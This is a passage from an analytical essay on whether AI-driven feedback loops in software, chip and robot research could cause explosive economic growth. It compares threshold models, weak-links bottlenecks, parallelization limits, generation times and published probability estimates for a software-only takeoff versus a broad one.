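| Other fields to AI | Total stock of chips growing 3.3-fold a year (Cunningham and colleagues), with no estimate of AI's contribution | The return half of the loop, not yet measured |

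## What the evidence implies for models of AI takeoff

Loops that are each too weak to cause explosive growth can still cause it together, so a forecast of takeoff depends on their combined strength. Davidson and colleagues estimated that strength for an economy in which AI takes over part of the work. With their figures, growth is explosive if

fY + 1·fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does: fY in producing goods and services, fS in research on AI software, fH in research on chips and fA in all other research. The numbers 1, 5 and 0.53 are returns to research, r. The 5 for chips and the 0.53 for other research are ultimately based on Bloom and colleagues' data on rising research effort.

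Suppose AI does 20% of chip research, and the supply of AI labour doubles. Chip research effort then rises by 15%, since 2^0.2 is 1.15. With an r of 5, chips eventually get 1.15^5, or 2, times as good. This doubles the supply of AI labour again, so the loop keeps itself going. If AI instead does 20% of production, doubling AI labour raises output by 15%, which lets people buy 15% more computers. AI labour then grows by only 15%, much less than the doubling that started the loop.

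| Share of tasks that AI does | Sum | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% everywhere | 0.75 | steady |
| 13% everywhere | 0.98 | steady, just below the threshold |
| 20% of chip research, nothing else | 1.00 | at the threshold |
| 100% of software research, nothing else | 1.00 | at the threshold |
| 50% of software research, 5% of everything else | 0.83 | steady |
| 100% of software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | explosive |

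In Davidson and colleagues' simulation of the last case, growth reaches infinity within six years.

The difference between the first two rows is as important as the threshold. By the formula for steady growth, loops with a sum of 0.75 make long-run growth about four times as fast as it would be without them, and loops with a sum of 0.98 make it almost 50 times as fast. Three percentage points of automation therefore separate a strong boom from growth that would look explosive for a long time.

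Nobody has measured the four shares. The closest figure to fS is Anthropic's 26% for the research and development that AI does under high-level supervision, but it covers only one company, and the formula needs tasks weighted by their cost. If fS were 26% everywhere, growth would explode once AI did about 11% of the tasks in the other three areas. AI probably does far less than that in most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

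### How much depends on chips

This sum leaves out most of the evidence on spillovers between fields, because Davidson and colleagues set direct spillovers between technologies to zero in the calibration. A better microscope, for example, does not help a chemist in their model. All four loops come from automation, so technologies help one another only by making the AI labour that does research cheaper or more plentiful.

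Adding direct spillovers of the size that Thompson and colleagues measured would change little. Their largest estimate, from oil drilling, was that 1% more computing improves performance by 0.11%. If each 1% improvement in chips directly raised productivity in the whole economy by 0.1%, the share of tasks that AI must do everywhere would fall from 13.3% to about 12.5%.

The returns to chip research matter much more.

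| Change to the calibration | Share of tasks everywhere at which growth explodes |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| r of one third for other research, instead of 0.53 | 14% |
| r of 0.5 for software, instead of 1 | 14% |
| r of 2 for software | 12% |
| r of 3 for chips, instead of 5 | 18% |
| r of 1 for chips | 28% |
| AI does no chip research | 40% |

There are good reasons to doubt the estimate of r = 5. It comes from transistor density alone, and it includes help from progress in other industries, which AI doing chip research would not automatically speed up. In the invented example of improving design software, where the true β for chips was 0.62 instead of 0.2, r would be 1.6. The threshold would then be 24%, and chip research alone could not pass it until AI did 62% of the tasks.

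Forethought starts from the same r of 5 and adjusts it. It counts only the human thinking in chip research, about 60% of the inputs, which lowers r to 3. It then doubles r because better chips also allow companies to train more capable models, and cuts it to about 4 because easy improvements run out. Some experts believe that the current way of making chips is near its physical limits, which would lower r further. Each adjustment is a judgement, so the data only loosely determine r, the most important number in the model.

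The history of chip design gives another reason for doubt. Engineers have used software to lay out and check circuits for decades. If that software had done a fifth of the work in 1990, the formula implies that chips would have improved faster and faster ever since. But their density has grown at a fairly steady rate. The software may have done a much smaller share of the work when tasks are weighted by cost, or the formula may overestimate the speedup because it assumes that doing more of one task can make up for doing too little of another.

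### Weak links

The assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. Davidson and colleagues accept that if tasks are harder to substitute for one another and people must always do some of them, no spillover is strong enough to make growth explosive. They also find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect AI to take them over slowly. They set the elasticity at 0.3, which makes every task a potential bottleneck, or "weak link". If people are equally good at every task and all move to the tasks that machines cannot do, unlimited AI labour raises output to at most

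(1 / share of tasks that people still do)^(1/(1 − σ))

times its old level.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Most that output can rise, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 720 times | 10,000 times |

The same ceiling applies to research effort. In Davidson and colleagues' calculation, AI that does 20% of chip research is enough to keep chips improving faster for ever. But with an elasticity of 0.3, research effort can rise by at most 38%. With an r of 5, that eventually makes chips about 4.9 times as good, a gain of roughly five years' normal progress. The loop then stops, and further gains would require more automation.

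Jones and Tonetti give two kinds of evidence for an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. First, most studies estimate the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be even lower, because part of the measured substitution comes from machines taking over new tasks. Second, the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen overall while computing has become vastly cheaper, as an elasticity below 1 predicts. The share rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

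These facts describe the whole economy and may not hold inside a research laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues report that the best attempt to estimate how well researchers and computing substitute for each other in AI research was inconclusive. A lower elasticity of substitution would greatly hinder a software takeoff, while a higher one would make the weak-links argument much less important.

Jones and Tonetti also used their model to ask where past growth came from. American business productivity has grown by 1.2% a year since 1950. They estimate that everything outside automation, including improvements in people's own productivity, contributed about −0.1 points, so machines account for the other 1.3. Since capital earns about 35% of income, machines must have improved about 3.7 points a year faster than people on the tasks they did. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87%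 of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, because weak links would soon have limited the gains from faster machines on old tasks.

Jones and Tonetti got their dates by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when. They call this step "heroic" and describe their numbers as preliminary.

They then simulated two futures. In both, automation produces more ideas, which allow more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy improve like the computer industry, where productivity grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, incomes become infinite in about 2060. Even that extreme case takes more than three decades, compared with six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation.

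Davidson and colleagues mostly agree with Jones and Tonetti about the mathematics, but they differ about how quickly the last tasks will be automated. Davidson and colleagues start with AI already doing all software research, while Jones and Tonetti assume that research drives automation at a rate based on the past. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor interprets Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario as 13% growth by 2040, but expects at least 30% because automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. The economy would double about every six years at 13% growth and every two and a half at 30%.

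The table of ceilings also shows why slow progress today is poor evidence against an explosion later. Suppose AI takes over another 1% of all tasks each year and does each of them in unlimited amounts, with σ at 0.3. Going from 20% to 21% raises output by 1.8%, going from 90% to 91% raises it by 16%, and going from 98% to 99% raises it by 169%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against, also finds that bottlenecks delay most of the growth until the last of them is removed. It considers bottlenecks unlikely to prevent explosive growth if full automation is possible, but it treats slow automation as one of the more compelling objections, because a large effect spread over many decades is not an explosion.

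Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links, and concludes that the large gains will come late.

In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, how slow the last part could be depends on data. Data from one task can help AI with another, a spillover of the kind the convergence thesis describes. These spillovers determine which tasks AI takes over first and how quickly. If every task is linked to every other through a chain of spillovers, machines eventually do almost everything, however poorly the tasks substitute for one another.

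But the spillovers do not change the long-run pace. As long as the amount of capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time. If it were 10% after 10 years and fell in inverse proportion to time, it would be 5% after 20 years and 1% after 100. If it halved every five years instead, it would fall from 10% to 1% in 17 years. Machines may be capable of the remaining tasks, but computing is scarce and people can do them more cheaply. Without continued investment in capital, spillovers between tasks give something close to a one-time boost.

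### Too many researchers and too little time

Even with no weak links, a million AI researchers may not get a million times as much done as one. Models such as Davidson and colleagues' allow for waste when more people work at once, but they assume that doubling research effort speeds progress by the same proportion however large the effort already is. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this cannot be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next.

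He adds a ceiling on the research effort that people or AI systems can usefully apply at one time. Better tools for dividing and combining work, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents, raise the ceiling. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual models are right. If it rises more slowly but still fast enough, progress still explodes, but later than those models predict. If it rises more slowly still, automating research raises the growth rate once, and then the acceleration ends.

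In the one-technology model, a takeoff requires the limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work together to rise faster than research gets harder. With an r of 1.2 for software, β is 0.83, so each 1% improvement in software would have to raise the limit by more than 0.83%. For chips, with an r of 5, the increase would only have to exceed 0.2%. The limit could therefore stop a software takeoff without stopping the chip loop. In Davidson and colleagues' sum, if only half of the growth in AI research effort in each field were useful, the threshold would rise from 13% to 23% of tasks in every field.

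AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can read each other's code and results immediately. But they may be too alike to have different ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects automation to cause a technological explosion eventually, but says hardly anyone has studied the ceiling. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording when extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the ceiling rises.

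The length of each round of a feedback loop also limits takeoff, because the loop cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless its rounds shrink towards zero. Toby Ord of Oxford University, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this length the loop's generation time. Agents can rewrite the instructions they work under in seconds, but developing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print the finest chips takes decades. Ord thinks the shortest loops improve too small a part of the system to cause runaway growth on their own.

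This casts doubt on the models' dates more than on their thresholds. Davidson and colleagues' equations let a better chip supply more AI labour as soon as it is designed. If a new generation of chips arrives every two years, only three arrive in six years, whereas a three-month loop would run 24 times. Google's latest TPU had 80% better performance per dollar than the one before, and three such improvements would multiply performance per dollar by only about six.

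If the chip loop is too slow to contribute, the sum in the simulated case falls from 1.33 to 1.08. The sum is still above 1, so the explosion still happens, but later. In a one-technology model that starts at the same growth rate, growth becomes infinite after about 21 years instead of six. If the returns to software research were also 0.9 instead of 1, the sum would be 0.98 and there would be no explosion.

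Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up only until the rounds cannot get any shorter, then hold steady at a much higher rate and finally flatten as AI nears some limit. Such a takeoff could carry AI far beyond human ability without following the equations all the way to the date when they reach infinity. Ord proposes that AI companies report their generation times, which they could do without revealing how they train their models.

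He also warns that some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. If an AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, its horizon would be infinite, but it might still be poor at learning a new job. So a steepening chart of time horizons is weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion than it looks.

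### What odds follow

Forethought's 2025 note turns the uncertainty about r into probabilities. These probabilities assume that AI and robots do all the work in each loop and that nobody deliberately slows progress. Forethought calls the note rough.

| Feedback loop | Estimate of r | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves software | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | 50% |
| AI designs better chips | about 4 | 65% |
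| AI and robots build more chip factories | somewhat above 1 | 80% |
| Software and chip design together | sum of the two | 75% |
| All three | sum of the three | 90% |

The robot loop has the best odds even though its r is barely above 1, because the odds depend on how sure we can be that r exceeds 1, not on how far above 1 it is. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots takes r above 1, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. For software and chips, r depends on how hard future ideas will be to find.

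If the three chances were independent, the probability that at least one loop would accelerate would be 96.5%. Forethought gives a lower figure, 90%, to allow for problems that would weaken all three loops at once, such as more intelligence turning out to be of little help in research. A low elasticity between tasks would be another shared problem, but it would matter less here because Forethought assumes that no tasks are left for people. Its odds therefore don't cover the decades in which people might still do the last few percent of tasks.

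The software figure rests on thin data. Past estimates of r range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for problem-solving programs, with 1.4 for the training of image recognition systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether the number of AI researchers would grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research, and estimates r by comparing progress in software with growth in the number of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues similarly estimate r at 1, because AI software efficiency and research effort each roughly triple every year. They note that effort may now be growing much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless software progress has sped up as well, the latest r is lower than 1.

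In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong records 8%, that effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. By October 2026, METR's measure of the pace at Anthropic had already reached 1.9 times its old level. The two measures are different, but a tripling looks more likely now than it did to most of those forecasters.

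### A takeoff in software and a takeoff across many fields

The same evidence bears very differently on two possible takeoffs.

In the first case, AI systems improve AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. The only term in the sum that matters is r times the share of software research that AI does. Growth explodes once AI does half of the research if r is 2, or 83% if r is 1.2, and it never explodes if r is below 1. Patent networks, experience curves and productivity statistics provide almost no evidence about r. The slow spread of steam power and the weak effect of solar panels on chip progress do not make a software takeoff less likely, because the loop does not pass through those industries. But AI research, like those industries, may have weak links.

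Computing is the most likely bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have cut the cost of training by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Many of the improvements seem to pay off only when companies also train larger models. If so, estimates of r from years when the supply of chips more than tripled annually are too high for a period when the supply is flat. They add that this pattern may be partly a result of choice, since researchers who expected more chips had good reason to look for methods that use them.

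A software takeoff could also remain narrow. AI might get very good at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing faster code, without getting much better at jobs where success is hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration in these narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. Software could then improve explosively while the economy grew much as before. But a narrow system might discover better ways of learning that carry over to everything else.

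The second takeoff runs through chips, robots, factories and the rest of research, and it is much closer to what the convergence thesis claims. It has more ways to succeed, which is why Forethought's odds rise from 50% to 90% as loops are added, and why automating 13% of work everywhere is enough in Davidson and colleagues' calculation, while software alone would need 100%. But it also depends on many more conditions. Chip research must keep its high returns when AI does it, and AI must take over physical and organisational work that it has barely begun to do. Each round of the loop must also wait for factories to be built, and local opposition can add to the delay. In the first three months of 2026, such opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects. The historical evidence is directly relevant to this takeoff, and most of it points to gains that arrive over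 decades.

Either takeoff could lead to the other. Much better software would speed up the design of chips and robots, and more chips would relieve the main limit on software research. Takeoff could therefore happen even if r for software were slightly below 1, since modest automation elsewhere could make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the software loop has a strength of 0.6. If so, AI would need to do about 6% of the tasks in production, chip research and other research to bring the sum to 1.

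AI could become dangerous before it greatly speeds up economic growth. Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because a chain breaks when any one link does. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI could run a farm or build a chip factory.
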